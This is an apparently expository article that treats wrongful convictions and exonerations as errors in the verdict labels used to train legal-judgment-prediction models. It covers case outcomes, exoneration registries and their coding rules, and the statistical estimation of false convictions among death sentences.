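# Wrongful convictions and exonerations as errors in verdict labels

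## What a verdict records and when it counts as wrong

A false conviction is the conviction of a person who did not commit the crime, whether or not anyone finds out. Some end in an exoneration, an official act that clears a convicted person after new evidence of innocence emerges. Lawyers and scholars have studied such cases for about a century, mostly to free or compensate those convicted and to prevent the same mistakes from recurring.

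AI developers have a newer reason to care about wrongful convictions. They train and test models on criminal cases, which requires a correct answer for each case, and they usually use the court's. The verdict label is the outcome, convicted or acquitted, recorded in the dataset as the answer the model should give. Whether a false conviction makes the label wrong depends on what the label is meant to represent, which in turn depends on how courts reach their outcomes.

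### How a criminal case ends

A conviction can come from a guilty plea, a jury, or a judge sitting alone (a bench trial). In American federal courts, pleas have almost replaced trials. The U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Type of Disposition and District* lists 82,042 defendants whose cases closed in the year to September 30, 2025. Of these, 76,514 were convicted: 75,151 pleaded guilty, juries convicted 1,189 and judges convicted 174. Another 5,336 had their cases dismissed, while juries acquitted 135 and judges acquitted 57. So about 98% of the convictions came from pleas, and fewer than 2% of all the defendants got a verdict after a trial. The proportions vary with the crime. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*, pleas account for 99.7% of federal immigration cases in fiscal 2025 but 74.8% of murder cases.

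When a defendant pleads guilty, no jury weighs the evidence, so the label mostly records the defendant's choice. The law professor Kent Roach thinks it is far too optimistic to assume that guilty pleas are mostly truthful. In *Justice for Less or Justice for More?*, Roach (2025) points to the British Post Office scandal, in which people who ran small post offices were charged with stealing because of a faulty computerized accounting system. Parliament cleared 700 to 900 of them by legislation in 2024, and most had pleaded guilty to lesser offenses. The scandal shows that a guilty plea is not proof of guilt, though we can't estimate from one scandal how often such pleas are false.

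The prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The Ninth Circuit's *Reasonable Doubt*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, defines this as proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt, though not proof beyond all possible doubt. A reasonable doubt may come from the evidence or from a lack of evidence, and jurors who have one must acquit, even if they do not believe the defendant is innocent. The commentary on the instruction warns courts against verdict forms that require jurors to find innocence beyond a reasonable doubt before acquitting.

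Jurors may not apply the standard of proof that the law intends. Research has found that the public ranks "clear and convincing" evidence, which is legally a weaker standard, above proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Because of this finding, Michigan's Model Jury Instruction Committee proposed adding the words "firmly convinced" to the state's jury instructions.

The choice of standard can decide a case by itself, as it did in *In re Winship* (1970). A New York family court judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law let the judge decide on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the theft was more likely than not, and he conceded that the proof might not meet the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, although no new facts about the theft had emerged, holding that the Constitution requires the criminal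 standard for both adults and juveniles accused of crimes.

Justice Harlan reasoned in a concurring opinion that a judge or jury cannot know for certain what happened in the past and can only form "a belief of what probably happened". The standard of proof sets how strong that belief must be. A lower standard would free fewer guilty people but convict more innocent ones. American law would rather free more guilty people and convict fewer innocent ones, because it treats convicting an innocent person as far worse than letting a guilty one go.

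### From judgment to label

Legal judgment prediction is the machine learning task of predicting a court's decision from a text describing the case. In the criminal version, according to *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a model reads the facts and predicts the applicable law articles, the charges and the prison term. One standard source is CAIL2018, a set of 2.6 million criminal cases that China's Supreme People's Court published. *The Judge Variable* (2025) notes that "not guilty" has no label of its own in this format and appears as one possible value of the sentence, alongside terms in months. Researchers using Chinese data have little reason to change this, because prosecutors drop weak cases before trial and, according to Lu and colleagues, the acquittal rate in public prosecutions has stayed below 0.1% since 2010.

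Training then turns the court's answer into a score. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Part of their reward concerns the charges. If the judgment contains $n$ charges and the model predicts $m$, of which $k$ are also in the judgment, this part of the reward is

$$\frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{k}{n}$$

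The first fraction penalizes charges that the model wrongly adds, and the second penalizes charges it misses. Suppose the court convicted on theft and fraud. Predicting both scores 1, predicting theft alone scores 1 × ½, or 0.5, and predicting no charge scores 0 by definition. These scores stay the same even if the defendant did neither, because the formula compares the prediction only with the judgment. Kang and colleagues describe their rewards as proxies and checked them against the ratings three legal experts gave to reasoning steps on 800 test cases (the correlations ran from 0.64 to 0.72). That check concerns how well the model reasons from the stated facts and cannot show whether those facts are true.

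Other datasets start from court dockets, the running administrative records of cases. *WCLD* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reduces about 11 million Wisconsin court records, some 2.5 million of them criminal, to 1.5 million rows. For a case with several charges, it keeps only the highest level of severity. It leaves out dismissed cases that produced no conviction. The label is whether the defendant reoffends within two years, not the verdict, but verdicts still affect the data because each row includes a count of the defendant's earlier offenses, drawn from the same records. A false conviction can therefore reappear years later as an earlier offense in data used to predict whether the same person will reoffend.

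### Three things a label can mean

A label of "guilty" can mean that the court convicted the defendant, that the evidence before the court justified a conviction, or that the defendant committed the crime. One English case shows the difference between the three.

In 1987 a court convicted Peter Sullivan of murdering Diane Sindall, who had died in Merseyside the previous August. In 2021 Sullivan applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), the public body that can send doubtful convictions back to the Court of Appeal. The commission obtained DNA information from samples from the time of the crime, and the profile did not match Sullivan (CCRC, 2025). The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction on May 13, 2025. *Peter Sullivan*, the University of Exeter's record of the case, lists 38 years in prison, affirmative evidence of innocence and no retrial.

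As a record of what the court decided in 1987, "guilty" is correct. (It does need a date. Since May 2025 the courts' own answer has been different, so an older copy of the data holds a decision that no longer stands.)

It is harder to settle whether the evidence justified the verdict. The jurors did not have the DNA result, so it cannot show that they misjudged what they heard. Sullivan later challenged the police interviews, the bitemark evidence and the supposed murder weapon. In 2021 the Court of Appeal refused him permission to appeal and held that the bitemark evidence had not been central to the prosecution, but the CCRC found evidence suggesting that it had been. The commission had declined to refer the case after an application in 2008, when forensic experts advised that further testing was very unlikely to yield a DNA profile. Careful people could disagree about whether the 1987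 verdict was reasonable on the evidence available then and still agree about whether Sullivan killed anyone.

As an answer to the question of who did it, the label is an error, as far as a DNA exclusion can establish that.

The same distinction applies to acquittals. If a guilty person is acquitted because the evidence was weak, the label correctly reflects the decision and the evidence but is wrong about whether the person committed the crime. Most datasets cannot record this difference. Lu and colleagues come closer with a collection of 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors. The prosecutors record separately whether the evidence was insufficient, whether the conduct was not a crime or the law excluded liability, and whether the suspect was guilty but should not be punished.

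Calling acquitted defendants "innocent" hides the difference between a verdict and what happened. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) assembled 3,412 South Korean acquittals under the name "Natural Innocent" and defined a false guilty rate as the share of innocent cases that a model predicts as guilty. Under the scheme they use, a court may acquit because the prosecution did not establish the offense, because the act was justified (e.g. self-defense), or because the defendant was not responsible for it (e.g. insanity). A defendant who acted in self-defense or while insane still committed the act. It is safer to read the false guilty rate as the share of cases labeled not guilty that a model predicts as guilty, without assuming anything about what the defendant did.

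### Innocent in fact and wrongly convicted in law

An appeal court can overturn a conviction because the trial was unfair, without deciding who committed the crime. Suppose the police unlawfully extract a true confession, and a court later throws out both the confession and the conviction. Changing the label in a dataset to "innocent" would replace a correct statement about what the defendant did with a false one.

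A fair trial can also convict an innocent person. When the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a hearing in 2009 for Troy Davis, a prisoner on Georgia's death row, Justice Scalia wrote in dissent that the Court had never held it unconstitutional to execute someone who had a full and fair trial but could later show actual innocence. At the hearing, Davis failed to prove his innocence by clear and convincing evidence, and Georgia executed him. Roach believes that English or Canadian courts would probably have found the conviction unsafe. If he is right, the legal status of the same verdict on the same evidence depends on the country.

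Roach uses "miscarriage of justice" for the widest class of wrongs, including unfair trials and unlawful detention. He uses "wrongful conviction" more narrowly, but includes convictions that a court finds unsafe or unreasonable even if nobody has proved innocence. He objects to limiting these terms to cases of proven innocence. Requiring such proof takes away the benefit of reasonable doubt that defendants have at trial and puts the burden of proof on the convicted person. Kathleen Folbigg, convicted in Australia of killing her four children, was acquitted after a public inquiry found reasonable doubt about her guilt, without having to prove that she had not killed them.

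Since 2014, England has applied the stricter test, which in effect requires people to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that they did not commit the offense in order to receive compensation. Victor Nealon received none, although DNA testing had excluded him. Compensation totaled about £14.7 million for 31 people in 2005/6, and about £2.4 million over the eight years from 2016 to 2024.

Roach is arguing about who deserves a remedy, whereas someone checking labels must still ask whether the person committed the crime. His objection applies there too, because proof of innocence usually requires surviving evidence that can be tested. A rule that counts only proven innocence as error would therefore leave Folbigg and Nealon in the data as correctly labeled guilty. A rule that counts every overturned conviction as a factual error would mislabel some guilty people as innocent. Official records seldom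 settle whether someone was innocent, because most legal systems have no verdict of "innocent", and the university-run registries of wrongful convictions do not claim to certify innocence either.

He also declines to call the acquittal of a guilty person a miscarriage of justice, because the state is more directly responsible for the people it imprisons. When verdicts are treated as labels, the neutral term "wrongful acquittal" can describe the acquittal of a person who committed the crime. Such an acquittal is a factual error, but counting it as an error does not imply that it is as bad as a false conviction.

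### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset. The amount of noise depends on which question the labels are taken to answer. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real court. They assume that every case ends in a conviction or an acquittal.

| Invented example | Convicted | Acquitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed the crime | 810 | 90 | 900 |
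| Did not commit it | 34 | 66 | 100 |
| Total | 844 | 156 | 1,000 |

All 1,000 labels correctly record what the courts decided, but 124 of them (34 false convictions and 90 wrongful acquittals) are wrong about whether the person committed the crime. More than half of the people labeled "not guilty", 90 of 156, are guilty.

The false conviction share, written *f*, is the proportion of convicted people who are innocent. Here it is 34/844, or about 4%. The innocent conviction rate, *a*, is the proportion of innocent defendants who end up convicted, here 34/100, or 34%. Both have the same 34 people on top and differ only in the denominator. If *p* is the share of defendants who are innocent and *c* the share of guilty defendants whom the courts convict, then

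$$f = \frac{ap}{ap + c(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.1, *c* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.34, this gives the 4% above. If the number of innocent defendants falls from 100 to 20 while *a* and *c* stay the same, *f* drops to about 0.8%. This happens because police and prosecutors have sent fewer innocent people to court, even though the courts are no better at recognizing innocence. A low *f* is therefore weak evidence that an innocent person who reaches court will avoid conviction.

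Harlan's trade-off also affects the total number of errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lower standard of proof led the same courts to convict 860 of the guilty and 50 of the innocent. False convictions would rise from 34 to 50 and *f* to about 5.5%, but wrongful acquittals would fall from 90 to 40, reducing the number of factually wrong labels from 124 to 90. Criminal courts deliberately accept the larger total, and their verdicts were never meant to be the best guess about what happened in each case.

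The error rates anyone can compute depend on which cases a dataset keeps. If the builders keep only convictions, the column of 844 remains. The share of factual errors in that column is *f*, which can be computed if someone can identify the 34 errors. But *a* can't be computed, because the data no longer include the 66 innocent people whom the courts acquitted.

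## Counting the errors that have been found

Nobody can identify all the false convictions in a real set of verdicts, so researchers keep lists of the ones that have been discovered. The University of California, Irvine, the University of Michigan and Michigan State University jointly run the main American list, the National Registry of Exonerations, which began in 2012. It covers exonerations since 1989 and keeps older ones in a separate collection. In November 2025 the registry announced its 3,750th case history (National Registry of Exonerations, 2025).

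Some people on the list may be guilty, and most innocent people who have been convicted are probably missing from it. The meaning of the count depends on how cases get onto the list.

### What counts as an exoneration

The National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data* defines an exoneration as a case in which a person was convicted and later, after a re-examination of the evidence, freed of every consequence of the conviction. This can happen through a declaration of innocence by an official with the authority to make it, a complete pardon, an acquittal on all charges connected with the crime, or a dismissal of all those charges. For the last three, the Registry also requires new evidence of innocence. Evidence counts as new after a trial if nobody presented it there, and after a guilty plea if the defendant and the court did not know of it when the defendant entered the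 plea.

The new evidence does not have to be the stated reason for clearing the person. A case that a prosecutor drops because the main witness has died would still qualify if evidence of innocence had emerged by then. Someone cleared because of reasonable doubt, as Kathleen Folbigg was in Australia, could also qualify.

The rule is stricter about possession. When a court throws out a driver's conviction because the police found the gun in an unlawful search of his car, he does not count as exonerated if nobody disputes that he knew the gun was there, but he can count if he has evidence that an officer planted it.

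*Declaration of Jessica Weinstock-Paredes* (Weinstock Paredes, 2023), a sworn statement for a Florida court by the Registry's research scholar, describes how the staff work from court filings, news reports and interviews with lawyers. The Registry does not investigate cases or decide for itself who is innocent. One researcher checks each case against the definition, writes a summary and codes it. Weinstock Paredes and then two faculty editors review the summary and codes, and an editor settles any disagreement. The staff screen out convictions that courts reversed on procedural grounds without evidence of innocence. These checks should catch misreadings of the public record, but they can't correct errors or gaps in the record itself.

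Other lists use different criteria. The Death Penalty Information Center's *For Inclusion on DPI's Innocence List* covers people sentenced to death and released since 1973. An acquittal on all charges or the prosecution's dismissal of them is enough for inclusion, and the criteria do not mention new evidence. A pardon counts only if it was based on evidence of innocence, whereas the Registry accepts a complete pardon granted for any stated reason, as long as such evidence has emerged. The same facts can therefore qualify a person for one list but not the other.

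### What the Registry records about each case

According to Weinstock Paredes, the staff code hundreds of variables. Six of the public codes cover what contributed to the conviction, such as a mistaken eyewitness or a false confession. Others record whether DNA testing helped clear the person, whether they had pleaded guilty, and whether any crime took place.

The National Registry of Exonerations applies a code to a case only when it has positive evidence for it, so a missing code does not mean the factor was absent, and many of the registry's totals are undercounts. For example, it found inadequate legal defense in 48 of the first 147 exonerations it recorded for 2024, so the true share was at least about 33%.

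Some of the coding rules could mislead anyone who uses the fields without reading them:

- The crime is the one in the conviction, not the original charge. If prosecutors charge murder and the defendant pleads guilty to manslaughter, the entry reads manslaughter.
- A guilty plea is not a confession. Someone who pleaded guilty but never made an admission to the police has no false confession code.
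- A no-crime exoneration is one in a case where the crime never happened. The Registry includes killings in legitimate self-defense, so a person in this category may have done the act that the prosecution described.
- If the month and day of a conviction since 1989 are unknown, the Registry enters June 30. Some of the exact-looking dates are therefore placeholders.

The National Registry of Exonerations' November 2025 upgrade let anyone download many more of these variables, including data on recantations, victims and the criminal investigation. The larger export includes the dates of the crime and the arrest, whether the first conviction came from a plea, a jury or a judge, whether a retrial ended in a second conviction, and whether other defendants in the same case were also exonerated. One field records why the police first suspected the person, such as a tip from an informant or a criminal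 record, although the Registry warns that this choice is sometimes subjective. Another marks people whose exonerations belong to a group with a common cause, and the yearly totals are hard to interpret without it.

### Yearly totals

The National Registry of Exonerations reported a record 87 exonerations for 2013 (*Exonerations in 2013*, 2014) and another record, 149, for 2015 (*Exonerations in 2015*, 2016). There were more than 250 in 2022. The *2024 Annual Report* (2025) listed 147 for 2024, and by April 2026 the Registry's staff had found eleven more from that year, bringing the total to 158.

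The Registry's annual report for 2025 counted 97 exonerations as of April 6, 2026, the lowest figure in any of its annual reports since the one for 2013. That number will also grow as more exonerations from 2025 are discovered, reaching about 104 if late discoveries add the same proportion as they have so far for 2024.

The Registry attributes the peaks in its totals to clusters of drug cases, but the lack of a large cluster explains only part of the fall in 2025. Violent crimes made up 84% of that year's exonerations, according to the Tennessee Innocence Project's *Wrongful incarceration & criminal justice reform in Tennessee* (2026). That is about 81 cases, down from 110 in the first count for 2024.

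These totals don't measure how well the courts did in the year concerned, because exonerations often come long after convictions. The average delay was 11.6 years, according to a 2022 Registry report that Weinstock Paredes attached to the declaration, and some cases take far longer. Kerry Max Cook, twice sentenced to death in Texas for a 1970s murder, won a new trial and then pleaded guilty in 1999 in return for his release. Two months later, DNA results linked another man to the evidence. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals did not declare Cook innocent until 2024, so a count of exonerations would have left him out for 25 years.

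### How local events drive the count

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, scores of people pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory had tested the substances police took from them. The tests later showed that the substances were not illegal drugs. The county prosecutors' conviction integrity unit, which re-examines old convictions, discovered the pattern, and exonerations followed over four years, ending in 2016. The National Registry of Exonerations put the number at nearly 200, but its report a year later gave nearly 140 for the same four years. Even the lower figure is more than half of the county's 232 exonerations by July 2025.

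The laboratory found these errors because it tested the samples even after the defendants had pleaded guilty. If a county's laboratory stopped work on a case after a guilty plea, the same false convictions would stand, and the county would look more accurate.

The Chicago cluster began with police sergeant Ronald Watts and officers under him, who planted drugs and weapons on people who were then convicted of possessing them. In 2022, 99 of the 105 drug-crime exonerations nationwide were in Cook County, which includes Chicago. For six years Illinois had more exonerations than any other state, mostly because of the Watts cases. In 2024 only one Watts case remained to be added, and Texas had the most exonerations, with 26, of which 17 involved Houston officer Gerald Goines.

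Published counts of the Watts cases differ, even though the cluster is well documented. The *2024 Annual Report* refers to more than 200 people, while the Registry's table of groups has 188. Some of the difference may arise because one source counts convictions and the other counts people. Several names appear twice in the list of Watts cases that the National Registry of Exonerations (2024) published, once for each of two unrelated wrongful convictions.

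The effect of a single event is even clearer in small places. The National Registry of Exonerations ranked counties in July 2025, when it had 3,711 cases. Swisher County, Texas, with about 7,000 inhabitants, had 35 exonerations, or 452 times the national average per head. All 35 came in 2003 and resulted from one undercover drug officer's misconduct in Tulia, the county seat.

### Group exonerations

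When misconduct comes to light, a court may throw out hundreds of convictions at once without looking closely at each defendant. The Registry keeps these in a separate Groups Registry, and some of the defendants also have individual entries. The National Registry of Exonerations' *48 group exonerations involving at least 37,351 defendants* gives both numbers for every group. These are some of them:

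| Group | Defendants | With an individual entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant Watts, Chicago | 188 | 188 |
| Undercover officer, Tulia, Texas | 35 | 35 |
| Gerald Goines, Houston | 38 | 37 |
| Sheriff's deputy, Jackson County, Florida | 88 | 1 |
| Gun Trace Task Force, Baltimore | 760 | 3 |
| Drug laboratory, Massachusetts (Annie Dookhan) | 19,000 | 0 |
| Second drug laboratory scandal, Massachusetts | 13,100 | 0 |

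Across the 48 groups, 374 of the 37,351 defendants (1%) have individual entries. The two Massachusetts scandals account for 86% of the defendants. Adding the Massachusetts defendants to the main list would raise its total from about 3,750 to nearly 36,000.

It makes sense to leave them out, because many of those defendants may have had the drugs. Dookhan, a chemist, falsified drug tests, so her results are worthless as evidence. In the terms used for Peter Sullivan's case, the evidence did not justify the convictions, but whether the defendants were guilty remains open.

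The distinction is less clear in Jackson County. Weinstock Paredes reports that a deputy there planted drugs and falsified reports of traffic stops, much as Watts's team did in Chicago. Yet only one of his 88 defendants has an individual entry, perhaps because the public record contains less about the others. Anyone who relied on the main list alone would miss 87 convictions that deserve at least as much suspicion as the ones in Chicago.

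### Who is looking

The number of exonerations also depends on whether anyone is looking for wrongful convictions. Of the 147 exonerations first counted for 2024, 93 involved a conviction integrity unit or an innocence organization, a non-governmental group that works to free innocent prisoners. All 15 in Pennsylvania came from Philadelphia, whose conviction integrity unit worked on eight of them. The National Registry of Exonerations can't tell how many would have happened without such help, but it notes that the number has grown over the past 10 to 15 years as these organizations have spread. It was unsure whether the growth would continue, because voters had just elected new head prosecutors in Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston.

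Cook County has 40 times as many exonerations per capita as Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, but it is hard to believe that its courts make 40 times as many mistakes. Tennessee has 41 known exonerations through the state courts since 1989. The Tennessee Innocence Project, which secured ten of them after its founding in 2019, argues that the number is low because the state catches fewer errors, not because it makes fewer. The organization has an interest in that conclusion, but the ten cases show that there were false convictions to find. They don't show that Tennessee's courts are as error-prone as those elsewhere, because a low count could come from few errors, little searching or both.

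The same caution applies to comparisons between continents. The European Registry of Exonerations had 144 cases by May 2026, about 4% of the American total, although Europe has more than twice as many people. The difference is not evidence that European courts are many times more reliable.

### Why a tally is not a rate

In *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Kansas death penalty law. The dissenters cited exonerations as a reason for caution. Justice Scalia replied in a concurring opinion that mistakes were extremely rare, and quoted an error rate of 0.027% for American felony convictions.

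The figure came from a newspaper article by Joshua Marquis, a prosecutor in Oregon. Marquis started with the 340 exonerations from 1989 to 2003 that the law professor Samuel Gross and colleagues had collected. (Gross later became the Registry's senior editor.) To be generous, Marquis supposed that the true number of innocent people was more than ten times as large, and rounded it to 4,000. He then divided by the roughly 15 million felony convictions of the same period:

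$$\frac{4{,}000}{15{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.027\%$$

The numerator is meant to be the number of innocent people among those convicted, so that the result is the false conviction share, *f*, but nobody had measured that number. Multiplying the count of known errors by ten or so seems generous only if you already believe that most false convictions are discovered.

The missing quantity is the discovery probability, *d*, the chance that a false conviction ends in exoneration. If courts convict *N* people and a share *f* of them are innocent, the number of exonerations *E* to expect is

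$$E = N \times f \times d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{E}{N} = f \times d$$

Dividing exonerations by convictions therefore gives the product of the two. A small result can mean that few innocent people are convicted, or that many are and almost none of them are ever cleared. With 340 exonerations and 15 million convictions, the answer depends entirely on the value of *d* that one assumes:

| Assumed *d* | Implied false convictions | Implied *f* |
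|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (Marquis's assumption) | 4,000 | 0.027% |
| 1% | 34,000 | 0.23% |
| 0.1% | 340,000 | 2.3% |

The data cannot favor any row over the others.

*d* also varies widely with the crime. Almost all of the 340 exonerations were for murder or rape, where sentences are long and there may be DNA to test. The 15 million convictions were for felonies of every kind, including many burglaries, thefts and drug offenses. Someone who serves eight months for a theft he did not commit has usually finished the sentence before any lawyer would take up the case. The fraction therefore has a numerator drawn mostly from two crimes and a denominator drawn from all felonies, and using it as an error rate assumes that the scarcity of exonerations for other crimes means those convictions were accurate. Among people sentenced to death, for whom researchers can estimate *f* more directly, it is at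 least about 4%, some 150 times Scalia's figure.

The two numbers don't cover the same people, either. A man convicted in 1980 and exonerated in 1995 is in the numerator but not the denominator, while one convicted in 2000 and exonerated in 2015 is in the denominator but was exonerated too late for the tally Marquis started from. With delays of more than a decade between conviction and exoneration, this mismatch affects a large part of any such list. The denominator also leaves out misdemeanors, which are rare among the exonerations (one of the 147 in the first count for 2024).

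The "success rate" also leaves out every acquittal, so it counts no wrongful acquittals as failures and cannot reveal the innocent conviction rate, *a*.

By 2025 the Registry had counted almost 4,000 exonerations, the number Marquis had offered as a generous guess at all innocent people convicted, known and unknown. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the Registry covers 36 years and his guess covered 15. But the count of 340 was clearly an early one that would grow.

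### When the exonerated person is guilty

An exoneration is a proxy for innocence, and some exonerated people may have committed the crime. A prosecutor may decline to retry an old case after witnesses have died, or new evidence may weaken the prosecution's case without refuting it. The National Registry of Exonerations warns that even its code for conviction integrity units does not necessarily mean that the prosecutors judged the defendant innocent.

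The evidence that a conviction was wrong is much stronger in some cases than in others. The National Registry of Exonerations reports that DNA testing excluded William Jamerson, convicted in Oklahoma in 1991, as the rapist, and that Bryan Hooper's chief accuser in Minnesota admitted committing the murder herself. In a Philadelphia murder case, by contrast, the exoneration followed a court's ruling that one of the detectives had a long record of tampering with witnesses. Such a ruling removes a reason to believe the defendant was guilty, but it does not identify who committed the crime.

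In *Commonwealth v. Brown*, a majority of Pennsylvania's Supreme Court defined "exoneration" as the vindication of someone proven innocent, and criticized the Philadelphia district attorney's office for using the word more broadly. Every Pennsylvania exoneration in the 2024 report came from Philadelphia, so the court's narrower definition could remove much of the state's total.

The Registry guards against counting guilty people as exonerated mainly by requiring new evidence of innocence and excluding cases where possession was undisputed. It also requires that the person be clear of all related charges, so someone whose murder conviction became a manslaughter conviction for the same killing does not qualify. It keeps most group cases off its main list, which removes many of the convictions that were overturned because an officer or chemist had lost credibility. These rules filter out the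 most obvious guilty cases, but they can't establish an error rate for the remaining cases because nobody has an independent record of who committed the crimes to compare them with.

Some exonerated people may have been guilty, but the effect on the count is probably small next to the number of undiscovered cases. If, for illustration, 10% of the 3,750 exonerated people were guilty, the number of known false convictions would fall by 375. In the 2022 report attached to the declaration by Weinstock Paredes, the Registry extrapolated from death sentences and estimated that American courts had falsely convicted at least several thousand people of murder alone in the previous 40 years. Its main list had 1,410 murder exonerations in early 2025. But if someone used the list to change verdict labels from "guilty" to "innocent", each of those 375 changes would make a correct label wrong, however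 many false convictions remained undiscovered.

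## Estimating false convictions among death sentences

The discovery probability, *d*, is probably highest for death sentences, because lawyers and courts keep reviewing these cases for years. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) estimates that *f*, the false conviction share, was at least 4.1% among people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004.

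### Why death row is different

Fewer than one in a thousand American prison sentences is a death sentence, yet these cases made up about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012, more than 130 times their share of sentences. This may be because capital trials produce more errors or because people find a larger share of those errors.

Gross and colleagues think death sentences lead to exonerations more often than other convictions in large part because they are examined more closely. Hardly anyone reviews an ordinary felony conviction, which usually comes from a guilty plea, and most of the people convicted never have a lawyer again. Almost every death sentence follows a jury trial. Courts review all of these cases on appeal, most of them several times, and the prisoners nearly always have lawyers while they remain on death row. Lawyers also pursue claims of innocence harder when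 the state may execute their client, and judges are more willing to accept those claims.

This attention lasts only as long as the threat of execution. If the pattern for sentences from 1973 to 1995 holds, courts will overturn the judgments against more than two thirds of people sentenced to death, and most of them will stay in prison for life. An innocent person who moves from death row to a life sentence loses most of the help that might have cleared him. Gross and colleagues therefore asked what share of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if they all stayed under that threat indefinitely.

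### What happened to 7,482 people

The U.S. Bureau of Justice Statistics keeps records of everyone sentenced to death since 1973, including when and how each person left death row. Gross and colleagues combined these records with the Death Penalty Information Center's list of exonerations. They counted 117 exonerations that resulted from proceedings begun by the end of 2004, and could match 108 of them to the government's records. On December 31, 2004, the whole group stood as follows:

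| Status | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% |
| Off death row, still in prison | 2,675 | 35.8% |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% |
| Died on death row of other causes | 298 | 4.0% |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% |

Even setting aside the people who had left death row, 1.6% is too low to serve as an error rate. Some of the 3,449 had arrived only a year or two earlier, and exonerations of people sentenced to death took about ten years on average.

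Gross and colleagues then divided the exonerations by whether the person was under threat of execution, which was sometimes a matter of judgment. Ronald Williamson, sentenced to death in Oklahoma in 1988, won a new trial in 1997, and DNA testing cleared him two years later while he was waiting for it. They counted him as under threat because the new trial could have ended in another death sentence. They also counted John Thompson of Louisiana, because the proceedings that freed him began while he was on death row. He asked for a new trial in 2001 and at first only had his sentence reduced to life imprisonment, but he appealed, and a jury acquitted him in 2003.

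On this definition, 107 of the 117 exonerations happened under threat and 10 did not. The researchers compared the two situations with a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much the rate of an event changes with a person's circumstances. Once the threat had gone, the exoneration rate was 0.131 times the rate on death row, or about one eighth. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.064 to 0.266, because only 10 exonerations happened without the threat, but even the upper limit is a drop of nearly three quarters.

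Part of the drop comes from how "under threat" is defined. Counting Thompson as under threat raises the rate on death row and lowers the rate off it. That is reasonable if the death sentence prompted the investigation, but it makes the difference between the two rates larger than a simple comparison by date of release would.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients drop out of a study before anyone knows whether the treatment worked. A standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which calculates the chance of an event at each moment using only the people still under observation.

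Suppose that 100 prisoners arrive on death row on the same day. The courts exonerate one of them, later resentence 50 to life in prison, and then exonerate one of the 49 who remain. The raw exoneration rate is 2 out of 100, or 2%. But only 49 people were still on death row when the second exoneration happened. The chance of getting through the first stage without being exonerated was 99/100, and the chance of getting through the second was 48/49. The estimated share who would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed is therefore

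$$1 - \frac{99}{100} \times \frac{48}{49} \approx 3.0\%$$

The extra percentage point comes from the 50 people who left. One in 49 of those who stayed was exonerated, so at the same rate about one of the 50 would have been exonerated too.

With real data the calculation has a step for every exoneration. If $e_i$ is the number of exonerations at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of people under threat just before it, the cumulative share exonerated by time $t$ is

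$$\hat{F}(t) = 1 - \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{e_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Time runs from each person's conviction, so someone convicted in 1975 and someone convicted in 1995 both start at zero. People drop out of $n_i$ when they leave death row for any reason or when the study ends.

Hughes (2014) explains in the National Geographic article *How Many People Are Wrongly Convicted* that the medical terms carry over oddly. The "disease" is a death sentence, the outcome researchers watch for is exoneration, and the "treatment" that makes exoneration less likely is a move to life imprisonment. The estimate describes the "untreated" patients, those who stay on death row.

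After 21.4 years under threat, the cumulative share of people exonerated was 4.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. The late part of the curve depends on few people, since only 216 had stayed on death row longer than that. One exoneration adds about 0.01 percentage points to the estimate when 7,482 people are under threat, but about 0.4 when about 217 are left.

### Were the people who left as likely to be innocent?

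The toy example gives the right answer only if the 50 prisoners who left would have been as likely to be exonerated on death row as the 49 who remained. If all 50 were guilty, the true figure is 2%. If five of them were innocent and would have been cleared on death row, it is 7%. Statisticians call this assumption independent censoring, and Gross and colleagues say there are strong reasons to think it is false here.

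They expect proportionately fewer innocent people among the 943 executed prisoners, because lawyers and courts examine a case most closely as the execution date approaches. They expect proportionately more among the 2,675 moved from death row to ordinary prison, because judges and governors who doubt a prisoner's guilt may reduce the sentence without clearing him. These biases shift the estimate in opposite directions, but the second group is nearly three times as large.

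In February 2025 the governor of Alabama, Kay Ivey, reduced Rocky Myers's death sentence to life without parole because she had too many questions about his guilt to execute him. She did the same for Toforest Johnson in October 2026, citing a lack of direct evidence. But according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025), officials gave possible innocence as a reason in only 26% of individual grants of clemency. When Oklahoma's governor spared Tremane Wood in November 2025, he said that the new sentence matched the one Wood's brother had received for the same murder. A court may also throw out a death sentence because of a legal error that has no bearing on who committed the crime.

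Gross and colleagues tested how much this could matter. They first supposed that nobody who was executed or resentenced would ever have been exonerated. Under that assumption, a person sentenced to death had a 2.2% chance of exoneration within 21.4 years, a 23.8% chance of execution and a 48.3% chance of resentencing. They then kept the chance for executed prisoners at zero but gave the resentenced prisoners twice the 2.2%:

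$$2.2\% + 0 \times 23.8\% + 2 \times 2.2\% \times 48.3\%$$

They report the result as 4.4%, with an interval of 3.4% to 5.3%. (The rounded numbers give 4.3%.)

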